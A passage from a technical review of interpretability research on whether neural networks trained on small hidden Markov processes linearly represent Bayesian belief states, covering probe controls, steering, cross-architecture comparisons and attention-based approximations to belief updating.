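They ran three controls. First, they applied the probe to earlier checkpoints of the same network. The fractal emerged gradually and the error fell during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the detailed pattern. Second, they fitted the probe to a random 20% of the contexts and found a similar error on the other 80%. Third, they kept the fractal but shuffled which belief belonged to which context. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so a projection from 64 dimensions can't produce just any picture.

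The second control is less strict than it looks. Each ten-token context shares its last eight tokens with eight others, and all nine lead to almost identical beliefs. A random fifth of the data contains at least one of those eight others 83% of the time, so the probe has usually been trained on a near-copy of the held-out context. Holding out whole groups of contexts with the same recent tokens would be a stricter test.

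Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. Probe error on held-out sequences fell along with the prediction loss, both roughly as power laws. In one network trained for 100 million updates, probe error eventually rose again and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute these beliefs exactly, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may settle on a nearby representation that it can compute, passing close to the ideal one on the way. A simple model of this idea correctly predicted the levelling-off before it appeared, but didn't fit the measured curve quantitatively. The parallel fall in the two errors is a correlation and doesn't show that better beliefs caused the better predictions.

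### When the next token gives the belief away

Mess3 makes an attractive picture but a weak test of the theory, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief. At these parameter values, the probability that the next token is a is

$$\Pr(a) = 0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1,$$

where $\eta_1$ is the probability of state 1, and likewise for b and c. The correct forecasts therefore form the same fractal at about two thirds of the size. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must have the information the probe looks for, whether or not it tracks anything about the more distant future. The finding that goes beyond this is that the relation is close to linear, which low loss doesn't guarantee.

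One can check any process for this problem before training a network. The probability of token $x$ after a context $w$ is $\eta_w T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$. If the vectors $T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$, one for each token, span the space of the minimal model, the next-token probabilities determine the predictive vector $\eta_w$. Spanning the space requires at least as many tokens as the space has dimensions.

Some of the more exotic processes have the same problem. In the Bloch Walk, the probability of a 0 is $0.25 + 0.069z$ and that of a 2 is $0.25 + 0.069x$, so two next-token probabilities determine the point in the disc. The Moon process has three tokens and three dimensions, and its three vectors also span the space. Riechers and colleagues include one process, FRDN, that avoids the problem. It has only two tokens but needs four dimensions, and they point out that its predictive vectors can't be recovered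 from next-token probabilities.

### Random-Random-XOR

Shai and colleagues' second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), avoids the problem too. It repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, and its source has five hidden states. One precedes the first random bit, two record that bit's value, and two record what the exclusive-or will be. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle can reach 36 belief states, which lie in the four-dimensional simplex over the five hidden states.

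Because the process has only two tokens, a next-token forecast is a single number, the probability of a 1. The 36 belief states give only 11 different forecasts, and ten of the states give a probability of one half. After 001010 and 001011, for example, the observer knows the position in the cycle, and the next bit is random in both cases. But if that bit is 0, the bit after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that represented only its next-token forecasts would represent the two contexts identically.

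RRXOR is therefore the stronger test, because the theory predicts distinctions that the next-token forecast doesn't reveal. Shai and colleagues left this experiment out of the post that first described their work. In a later review of the post, Shai named the omission as the most concrete thing to change, because RRXOR tests more directly for information beyond the next token.

The probe failed on each layer alone but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers. They had expected the final layer to lose some distinctions. That the probe failed on the other layers too suggests that the network spreads its representation of belief states over several layers.

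To check that the geometry captured more than next-token probabilities, they measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the probe's output. These distances matched those between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but those between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. For Mess3, both matched well, as expected.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 is weaker evidence than it seems. Regression fits the probe to the true beliefs, so a good fit guarantees a high first figure. The second figure is then low mainly because distances between beliefs differ from distances between next-token predictions in RRXOR itself. The stronger evidence is that the fit worked even for states with identical next-token predictions.

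Even that needs more controls than Mess3 did. Only 1,046 contexts of up to ten tokens can occur in RRXOR, and the joined layers give the probe 256 inputs, so a regression would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the targets were random. On Mess3, with 64 inputs and 88,572 contexts, it would explain less than 0.1%, which is why the shuffled points collapsed to the centre. Shai and colleagues report the shuffled and held-out fits for Mess3 only. They do show that the probe's error on RRXOR fell as the network's predictions improved, which would not have happened if the fit were due entirely to the number of inputs.

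### How a good fit can mislead

An untrained network is a useful control because its random weights still mix the tokens into many combinations, which a regression can use. Riechers and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.002 for a transformer trained on Mess3 and 0.050 for the same design with random weights, with all layers joined in both cases. They take the higher error to confirm that training creates the geometry. But 0.050 is already small next to the baseline of 0.7, and the probe accounts for about 99% of the variance in the beliefs before training. The effect of training is in the remaining 1%, which contains the fine detail of the fractal. On this task, a high $R^2$ by itself would therefore be poor evidence that training created the geometry.

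The advantage of trained networks can disappear. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states and six tokens, varying how clearly the tokens reveal the state. The table gives the average divergence, in nats, between the beliefs decoded by the probe and the true ones.

| Input to the probe | Clear tokens | Less clear | Unclear |
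|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |

A plain list of the last four tokens did at least as well as the trained network in every setting. X concludes that the beliefs are accessible in the activations, but that the probe is not reliable evidence that the network learned them. More generally, a probe can reconstruct information that the network never learned as a separate variable, a criticism X traces to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Belinkov (2022).

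However, these networks had trained very little. Each made at most 30 passes over 1,200 sequences in batches of 256, or about 150 updates, compared with a million for Shai and colleagues. Training stopped once the loss was within 0.02 nats of the optimum. In the setting with unclear tokens, perfect knowledge of the hidden state would lower the loss by less than 0.02 nats, so a network that ignored the context would have met that standard. The table is a good reason to always run these two controls, but it provides little evidence about networks that predict nearly perfectly.

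A linear probe fitted to all the layers together may also compute part of the belief itself. Each component of a transformer reads the residual stream at only one depth, but the probe can combine an early vector with a late one. If the beliefs appear only in such a combination, the network contains the information, but no part of it may ever have the whole belief available.

Short contexts make these results harder to interpret. Mess3 has only 59,049 sequences of ten tokens, and the network trained on 64 million samples, so each sequence appeared about a thousand times on average. Accurate beliefs on those sequences therefore don't show whether the network has a general method of updating or something closer to a large table. The last two tokens alone also account for about 90% of the variance in the beliefs in this version of Mess3. Tests on contexts longer than any in training would be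 more informative, but a transformer with a fixed number of learned positions can't process them.

### Changing the activations

None of these controls shows that the network uses the beliefs a probe finds. To test that, an experimenter changes the activations so that the probe reads a different belief, then checks whether the network's predictions change to match. A small source suits this test because the correct prediction is known for every belief.

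Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They compared three ways of choosing a plane in the final layer: ordinary regression, ridge regression and Distributed Alignment Search. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, and they used the $\lambda$ that gave the best steering. Distributed Alignment Search does not use decoding. It searches for directions along which replacing one input's values with another's changes the output as predicted. They moved the belief from starting points near each corner of the triangle to 496 target beliefs and compared the network's output with the correct probabilities.

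| Method | Squared error in reading beliefs | Squared error in output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the beliefs best, but steering with it had almost no effect on the output. The ridge probe decoded them about 40 times less accurately but steered the network mostly as predicted. Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because the ordinary probe also decoded better on contexts it had not seen.

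The formula for the probe's weights explains how this can happen. Along each principal direction of the activations (the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently), the weight is

$$\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. With $\lambda = 0$, a direction with almost no variance gets a huge weight if it has even a slight covariance with the belief. The probe then registers a large change in belief from a minute change in activation, so steering with it makes only a minute change, in a direction that doesn't affect the output. In this network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Variation that small is probably rounding error. The penalty stops the denominator from vanishing.

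The choice of layer also contributed. After the final normalisation, a Mess3 network only has to compute three scores, one per token. Adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so only two of the 64 directions can affect the output at that point, and they carry differences between log-probabilities. A linear probe confined to those two directions should give a distorted triangle, and both methods that steered well gave one. Some of the detail in the nearly perfect fractal therefore comes from directions that don't affect the final prediction. Those directions may contain leftovers from earlier layers, where the network could have used them, but steering at the last layer can't show whether it did.

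RRXOR would allow a more specific experiment. A researcher could edit the activations after 001010 so that the probe decodes the belief for 001011. The next prediction should stay at one half, and the prediction after that should reverse. This delayed effect would be evidence that the network carries and uses information about tokens beyond the next one. Seeing no effect would be harder to interpret, because a transformer can recompute the answer from the earlier tokens.

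X tried a coarser intervention, sorting the activations into four clusters and matching each to a hidden state. Replacing an activation with one from another cluster changed the output far more than replacing it with one from the same cluster, by 0.227 nats when the tokens were clear and 0.072 when they were less clear. Setting an activation to a cluster's average also moved the output towards the prediction for the matching state. With unclear tokens, though, a wrong cluster's average worked almost as well as the right cluster's. These swaps show that differences between clusters affect the output, but four clusters are a crude substitute for a continuous set of beliefs, and the experiment didn't test the finer geometry.

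An intervention can also show when a network starts to depend on a geometric structure. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a subspace that tracks the number of characters for predicting line breaks. Removing the subspace early in training had no effect, but removing it damaged the predictions more and more as the structure formed. Repeating this experiment with the belief plane of Mess3 or RRXOR would give better evidence of causation than the parallel curves of probe error and loss.

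Results for larger models are less clear because there is no known source to check them against. Emneby and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama-2-7B when they probed for people's years of birth. Steering with ordinary regression did no better than leaving the model alone, while steering with ridge regression roughly halved the error. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief-like triangles in Gemma-2-9B and pushed the model's activations towards their corners. A second language model judged whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. Eight candidate structures scored between 0.12 and 0.42, but three controls built from random groups of features scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one candidate both steered better than all the controls and predicted the next token better than its best single feature did.

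## Repeating the test across architectures

A good fit in a transformer could reflect the architecture rather than the process. If the belief geometry comes from the process, it should also appear in networks without attention that carry the past forward in a fixed-size state. Riechers and colleagues credit Keenan Pepper with the first confirmation, a June 2024 hackathon project that found belief geometry in recurrent networks trained on classical processes. They then ran a larger comparison in the study that introduced the Bloch Walk.

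### Four networks on four processes

The researchers trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a vanilla RNN on each of four processes: Mess3, the Bloch Walk, the Moon process and FRDN. All 16 networks had four layers of width 64 and trained on sequences of eight tokens, in most cases for four million updates on batches of 128 sequences. They then fitted a separate linear probe to each network, using the activations of all its layers.

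FRDN belongs to the older family of processes, mentioned above, in which an angle determines whether a finite hidden Markov model exists. It has two tokens, a and b, and a four-dimensional GHMM with the matrices

$$T^{(a)} = \omega\, \pi_0, \qquad
T^{(b)} = \lambda \begin{pmatrix} 0 & & \\ & 1 & \\ & & R \end{pmatrix}.$$

The blank entries are zero, $R$ is the two-by-two matrix for rotation by $\alpha$, $\pi_0$ is a row vector, and $\omega$ is the column vector $\mathbf{1} - T^{(b)}\mathbf{1}$. The experiments use $\lambda = 0.49$ and $\alpha = 2000$ radians, which is equivalent to a rotation of about 112°. No finite hidden Markov model generates the process at this angle, but a three-level quantum memory does.

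An a resets the predictive vector to $\pi_0$, whatever came before. Each b after that rotates the last two coordinates by another 112°, before normalisation. After a reset, the forecast therefore depends only on the number of b's since the last a, and it goes up and down as that number grows:

| b's since the last a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a comes next | 0.388 | 0.548 | 0.751 | 0.082 | 0.425 | 0.758 | 0.287 |

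In FRDN, the next-token forecasts after two b's and after five are nearly the same, but if another b follows, the probability of an a drops to 0.082 in one case and 0.287 in the other. The predictive vector has three free coordinates, which a single next-token probability can't determine. FRDN is the only one of the four processes with this property, so only FRDN tests for more than the next-token forecast.

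The table gives the root-mean-square errors that Riechers and colleagues report. "Markov" means a fit to the belief states of a simpler model that predicts from only the last three tokens. "Untrained" means a fit to the true geometry from a network with random weights.

| Process | Fit | Transformer | LSTM | GRU | Vanilla RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | True geometry | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
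| | Untrained | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Bloch Walk | True geometry | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| | Markov | 0.066 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| | Untrained | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| FRDN | True geometry | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| | Markov | 0.162 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| | Untrained | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Moon | True geometry | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
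| | Markov | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| | Untrained | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.097 |

The probe recovered the true geometry from all 16 trained networks, and training reduced the error by a factor of more than ten in each. For the Bloch Walk, Riechers and colleagues also tracked the error in the transformer and the LSTM during training. In both, it fell along with the prediction loss, dropping by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 epochs. The error was higher in the early layers than in the later ones, and lowest when the probe used all the layers together.

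### How much the comparison establishes

Probes on the untrained networks already do quite well. In the Bloch Walk, a probe on a network with random weights has an error of 0.06 or 0.07, while always guessing the centre of the disc would give an error of about 0.5. As with Mess3, training mainly adds the fine detail.

The Markov figures are harder to interpret because they aren't on the same scale as the others. After three tokens, the third-order model's belief state assigns probability 1 to the sequence of the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk, this belief state is a vector with 64 entries, whereas the true predictive vector has three. A better comparison uses the angles between pairs of belief states. In the transformer and the LSTM, the probe's output matched the true angles with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. For the Markov model, the $R^2$ was between 0.42 and 0.56 on the Bloch Walk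 and 0.36 on the Moon process. This is good evidence that the networks don't keep an exact record of the last three tokens in linear form, but they could still use a classical approximation with fewer states or a different kind of memory.

FRDN gives the probe only 16 different predictive vectors to fit, because it has just 510 contexts of up to eight tokens and each "a" resets the vector. The probe also has 256 inputs, enough for an ordinary regression to explain about half the variance in 510 random targets. The untrained networks control for this, since their probes had the same number of inputs but errors above 0.05. The trained networks therefore do contain distinctions that the next-token forecast lacks, but the test covers only 16 points, too few to show a detailed shape.

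Each combination of network and process appears once, with the same random seed, so we can't tell whether the difference between 0.005 for the transformer and 0.001 for the LSTM on the Moon process would persist with a different seed. Riechers and colleagues also used different settings for the FRDN and Moon process transformers, which they found trained better that way, and those two networks saw 6.4 million sequences instead of 512 million. Every network in the table has the same depth and width, although the paper describes the geometry as invariant to the choice of hyperparameters.

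Short contexts are a problem here too, since a network saw each of the 65,536 possible eight-token sequences in the Bloch Walk thousands of times on average. But recurrent networks can process sequences longer than those they trained on, which would allow a stricter test. If an LSTM's state still followed the predicted geometry after a hundred tokens, the network would almost certainly have learned a general update. Riechers and colleagues report results only for contexts within the training length.

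*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (ICML 2026) reports the same pattern in the same four types of network, for a classical, a quantum and a post-quantum process. In each case, a single affine map decoded the predicted geometry, and the fit was far better than for finite-order Markov models. This evidence therefore covers attention and three kinds of nonlinear recurrence, but no state-space models or hybrids.

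### When every sequence has its own source

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report quite different results in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. For every training sequence, they drew a new random hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five observation symbols. Each sequence began with a ten-token header that encoded the model's transition and emission probabilities, followed by 20 observations. No source appeared twice, so the networks could not memorise them.

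Agarwal and colleagues also used a different measure, the absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the exact Bayesian answer, averaged over positions. They compared a transformer, a Mamba model, an LSTM and an MLP that received the whole context as one long input.

They used two other tasks. In the bijection task, each sequence has its own random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network sees some pairs and predicts the output for a new input. In the recall task, it sees 16 pairs of a cue and a target, each from a vocabulary of 256, and then gives the target for a cue.

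| Network | Bijection, error in bits | HMM filtering, error in bits | Recall of 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

On HMM filtering, the LSTM did no better than the MLP, although it had more parameters than any other model. Its internal states were also poor. A single direction accounted for 92% of the variance in its last layer, and a linear probe explained almost none of the variation in the exact belief's uncertainty ($R^2 = 0.004$). In Mamba, the largest direction accounted for 22% of the variance, the same probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.40, and the activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

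Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian prediction has three components: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by their content. On their account, transformers do all three, Mamba does the first two, and LSTMs do only the first.

### Why both results can hold

Taken literally, that account conflicts with the first table. The hidden state in Mess3 changes over time, so a predictor has to carry its belief about that state forward. The LSTM's activations contained these beliefs with an error of 0.001, so an LSTM can learn to do this for some sources.

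The likeliest explanation is where the update rule has to be. With a fixed source, the matrices $T^{(x)}$ are the same in every sequence, and training can build them into the weights. Each token then selects one of a few fixed maps, and the state only has to hold the current belief. With a new source in every sequence, the network has to compute

$$\eta'_j \propto E_{jx} \sum_i \eta_i\, T_{ij},$$

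where $\eta$ is the belief before the observation $x$ and $\eta'$ is the belief after it. The header gives both $T_{ij}$, the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $E_{jx}$, the probability that state $j$ emits $x$. The network has to multiply numbers it has read by other numbers it has computed, at every step. The two matrices contain 40 independent probabilities, and the belief adds four. A recurrent network that predicts optimally must keep all of this information in its state, while a transformer can look up the header whenever it needs it.

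Computational mechanics also covers this case, because all the sequences together form one non-ergodic process. The source's hidden state includes the two matrices, and the causal states must distinguish different headers as well as different beliefs. But the theorem applies only to networks whose loss is close to the minimum. An LSTM with an error of 0.4 bits per prediction is far from it, so its disordered activations aren't evidence against the theory. This LSTM shows that a network of ample size may not reach the loss at which the theorem applies.

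The bijection results in the table fit this explanation. The LSTM handled the bijections well, although they are also new in every sequence. No input repeats in that task, so the best prediction is always an equal probability for every output not yet seen. The network has to remember which outputs have appeared, and these vary from sequence to sequence, but it updates its memory by the same rule for every bijection. The task is therefore easier for a recurrent network than its $20!$ possible mappings suggest.

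A similar case comes from Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*. Each of their sequences follows a new random Markov chain, in which the last $k$ tokens determine the next-token probabilities, and there is no header. The network has to estimate those probabilities by counting. For two tokens, the best estimate that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta},$$

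where $n$ is the number of times the current $k$ tokens have occurred before, $n_j$ is how often $j$ followed them, and $\beta$ describes how the chains were drawn. The counts differ between sequences, but the counting rule is always the same. A Mamba model with a single layer matched this estimate closely. A transformer needed two layers.

Mamba succeeded only with a small component, a convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. To add one to the count of "0 followed by 1", the update must have access to both tokens at once. The model learned chains of order $k$ only if the convolution covered at least $k+1$ tokens. So knowing that a network is recurrent is not enough to predict whether it can infer a source from the context.

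Agarwal and colleagues' own explanation of the LSTM's failure is less convincing. They attribute it to fixed gating, whereas Mamba's updates depend on the input. But an LSTM's gates also depend on the current input, as well as on its previous state, while Mamba's update at each layer depends only on that layer's input. The form of the gates therefore doesn't explain why Mamba succeeded and the LSTM didn't.

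Training may be part of the answer. The LSTM in the filtering experiment had nine layers and trained for 100,000 steps, compared with four layers and four million updates in the study by Riechers and colleagues. Depth alone can't be the reason, because a nine-layer LSTM learned the bijection task. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to what the networks achieved "under our training protocol" and acknowledge that a different initialisation can improve Mamba's copying.

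Their transformer results are a reason for the same caution. The transformer in the comparison had an error of 0.049 bits, while another of nearly the same size, which they had optimised for the task, reached 0.000075. The two transformers' errors differ by a factor of about 650, whereas those of the compared transformer and the LSTM differ by a factor of eight. Mamba's lead over the transformer on HMM filtering is therefore weak evidence about the two designs. The paper also describes what the networks predicted in this task inconsistently, as the hidden state in one section and the next observation in another. Training on hidden states would not be next-token prediction.

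Neither study ran the decisive experiment, which would train the nine-layer LSTM on a single fixed hidden Markov model for the same 100,000 steps, and the four-layer LSTM on a new hidden Markov model in every sequence for four million steps. If the explanation is right, the nine-layer network should succeed and the four-layer network should struggle. If the nine-layer network failed on the fixed model too, the cause would be its training.

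The recall task depends more on memory. Before the cue arrives, no one can know which pair will matter, so the causal state has to include all 16. At 16 bits each, the pairs take 256 bits. The LSTM had room for that in principle, with 128 numbers in each layer's state. But it would have to learn to store every pair separately and retrieve the right one, and it scored 0.5%, about what guessing among 256 targets would give. A transformer keeps the pairs in its record of past tokens without having to learn any of this. Mamba came close to the transformer but needed two and a half times as many passes over the training data.

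### Good predictions without a consistent state

The studies discussed so far use sources with known probabilities. Other researchers have used games and maps, where each state allows only some moves. They found that networks can choose permitted moves almost every time while tracking the state poorly.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The state is the current intersection and the destination. If two routes lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both, and the compression score measures how often it does. The researchers also forced random detours on the network and counted how many of its routes were still valid.

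| Training routes | Valid next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest paths on a perturbed map | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

These results are consistent with the link between low loss and distinct states. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the exact rules if and only if it allows exactly the right next tokens in every state. They point out that being right in nearly every state is a much weaker condition. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A network that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

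Making a valid top choice is also a much weaker requirement than reaching a loss near the minimum. Shortest paths contain no detours, so one might expect a network that learned only its training distribution to collapse after a detour, as this one did. Random walks cover many more situations, and the network trained on them handled detours even though its compression score was only 0.50.

For the perturbed maps, correct prediction may account for part of the low compression score. Each route is the shortest path on a map with randomly altered street lengths. The turns already taken are evidence about which streets are long on that map, so two routes to the same intersection can justify different forecasts, even with the same destination. The causal states of this process therefore distinguish more than the current intersection and destination, and an ideal predictor would also get less than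 a perfect compression score.

The probe results are harder to reconcile with belief geometry. A linear probe identified the right intersection in at least 90% of cases, yet the same networks allowed different continuations from identical positions. The activations contained the state, but the predictions also depended on the route leading to it.

All the networks trained for that study were transformers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used another method to compare five architectures. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a trained network on a few labelled sequences. A network that generalises by state should give the same label to new sequences that lead to the same state, and should not systematically give the same label to sequences that lead to different states. They repeated this with many random labellings. Scores run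 from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

In one task, a walker on a lattice of five positions in a line moves left, moves right or stays. The other task is Othello, with the board as the state. The networks' top choices were always legal on the lattice and were legal about 90% of the time in Othello.

| Network | Lattice: same state | Lattice: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
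|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The LSTM has the best scores on the lattice and the worst in Othello, so the architectures have no general ranking. The transformer came last on the lattice, which fits the theory's weaker requirements for attention. The three middle positions allow the same next moves, and a transformer can recount the earlier moves at each step instead of storing the position. In Othello, training the transformer on games first gave no improvement over fine-tuning it from random weights, which scored 0.708 and 0.843.

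All five designs were more likely to give two different states the same label if those states allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to generalise by next-token classes, which are coarser than causal states. They may still represent the finer distinctions, because fine-tuning on a few examples measures which distinctions a network uses most readily. A probe trained on thousands of contexts can find information that has little influence on what the network learns next.

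### What the networks share

When a small source stays the same throughout training and a network predicts it almost perfectly, a linear map can recover the predictive vectors from the network's activations. This holds for attention and for three kinds of recurrence, though each network needs its own map. The predictive vectors in these experiments vary in two or three dimensions, while the probe takes 256 activations as input, so two networks could share the geometry and differ in nearly everything else. The comparison didn't include steering, so it doesn't establish that all four designs use the geometry, or that they use it in the same way.

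Different architectures can reach the same loss but arrange the computation differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a process in which the best prediction depends only on a walker's position relative to a target and the time remaining. In transformers, the first attention block extracted these quantities, and later layers turned them into next-step probabilities. When the constraints on the walker changed, the representation after the first block stayed the same and the later layers adapted. Recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss without a separate stage for extracting these quantities. A researcher who had studied only transformers might have wrongly attributed that stage to the process.

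## Deriving how one architecture approximates the ideal predictor

Bayesian updating is recursive, because each new belief depends on the one before it. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it can't use the belief it computes at one position to compute the next. Piotrowski and colleagues added an attention layer's restrictions to the theory, derived an approximation to the ideal beliefs that the layer could compute, and looked for it in transformers trained on Mess3.

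### Adding up separate corrections

An attention head in the first layer outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token so far. Each value vector depends only on its own token and position. The head can therefore use what each token reveals by itself about the current hidden state, but it has no value vector for what two tokens reveal together.

Let $p_z$ be the probabilities of the hidden states just after a token $z$, for an observer who has seen nothing else:

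$$p_z = \frac{\pi T^{(z)}}{\pi T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

If $z$ arrived $n$ steps ago, the source has moved $n$ times since then, and the observer's probabilities are now $p_z T^n$. Their difference from $\pi$ is the token's correction. The constrained belief update adds up the corrections from all tokens up to the current position $d$:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left(p_{z_s} T^{d-s} - \pi\right).$$

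For Mess3 with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, observing one a gives the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) to the uniform belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each later step multiplies that correction by 0.55. After ab, the a contributes (0.147, −0.073, −0.073) and the b contributes (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). Adding both to the uniform belief gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127).

| Context | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
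|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| aa | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| ab | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| aaa | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
| long run of a's | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

A little algebra shows where the two columns part. Write the previous belief in state $j$ as $1/3 + u_j$, the new token's correction as $\delta_j$, and the factor 0.55 as $\zeta$. Bayes' rule then gives

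$$\eta'_j = \frac{1/3 + \zeta u_j + \delta_j + 3\zeta u_j \delta_j}{1 + 3\zeta \sum_i u_i \delta_i}.$$

The constrained update keeps the first three terms of the numerator and drops every term that multiplies an old correction by a new one. After ab, the dropped terms in the numerator are −0.059, −0.059 and +0.029, and the denominator is 0.912.

These products are small when each token carries little information, so the approximation is best then. At $\alpha = 1/3$ the tokens carry none. Piotrowski and colleagues found that their networks closely matched the constrained beliefs for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and deviated increasingly outside that range. For the values in the original fractal experiment, $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the formula gives state 1 an impossible probability of 1.29 after only two a's.

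The formula would be exact if the hidden state never changed and the network added logarithms. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes this case, in which the logarithm of the belief in a fixed hypothesis is a sum of one term per observation, plus a normalising constant. When the tokens are independent given the hypothesis, each term depends on a single token, and an attention head can add the terms in any order. The difficulty in Mess3 comes from the hidden state changing between tokens.

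The correct formula for this calculation is in the appendix of the February 2025 preprint. The main text replaces $p_z$ with $\pi T^{|z}$, where $T^{|z}$ is $T^{(z)}$ with each row rescaled to sum to one. After the symbol a, that gives state 1 a probability of 0.522, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.6. In Mess3, the replacement only shrinks every correction to 71% of its proper size, so the two formulas produce the same shape.

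### How the eigenvalues set the attention pattern

If the hidden transition matrix $T$ is diagonalisable, one can write its powers as $T^n = \sum_\lambda \lambda^n T_\lambda$, where $T_\lambda$ projects onto the directions that belong to the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The eigenvalue 1 contributes $\pi$, which cancels. What remains is

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\ \sum_{\lambda \neq 1} \lambda^{d-s}\, p_{z_s} T_\lambda.$$

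In this form, an attention weight can supply the factor $\lambda^{d-s}$, which depends only on how far back the token is, and a value vector can supply $p_{z_s}T_\lambda$, which depends only on which token it is.

Mess3 has the eigenvalue 1 and the eigenvalue $1-3x$, which occurs twice. With $x = 0.15$ the formula becomes

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} 0.55^{\,d-s}\,(p_{z_s} - \pi).$$

The attention a token receives should therefore fall by a factor of 0.55 with each further step, whatever the tokens are. A token's value vector should point in the same direction at every position.

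Softmax adds a complication, because the weights at each position must sum to one. This pattern satisfies all the conditions:

| Current position | Weight on token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | | | |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | | |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.450 | |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.450 |

In every column, each weight is 0.55 times the one above it. The first token gets the weight left over from the others, which is more than its share, so its value vector must be 45% as long as theirs to compensate. The attention layer then supplies each correction in full, and the token embeddings need no component in the plane of the triangle.

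### The pattern in trained transformers

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each pair of $\alpha$ and $x$, each with a 64-dimensional residual stream and about 15 million training tokens. They then ran all sequences of up to ten tokens through each network and analyzed the activations with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions of greatest variation without using the predicted beliefs, so a good match to those beliefs is less likely to arise by chance than with a fitted probe.

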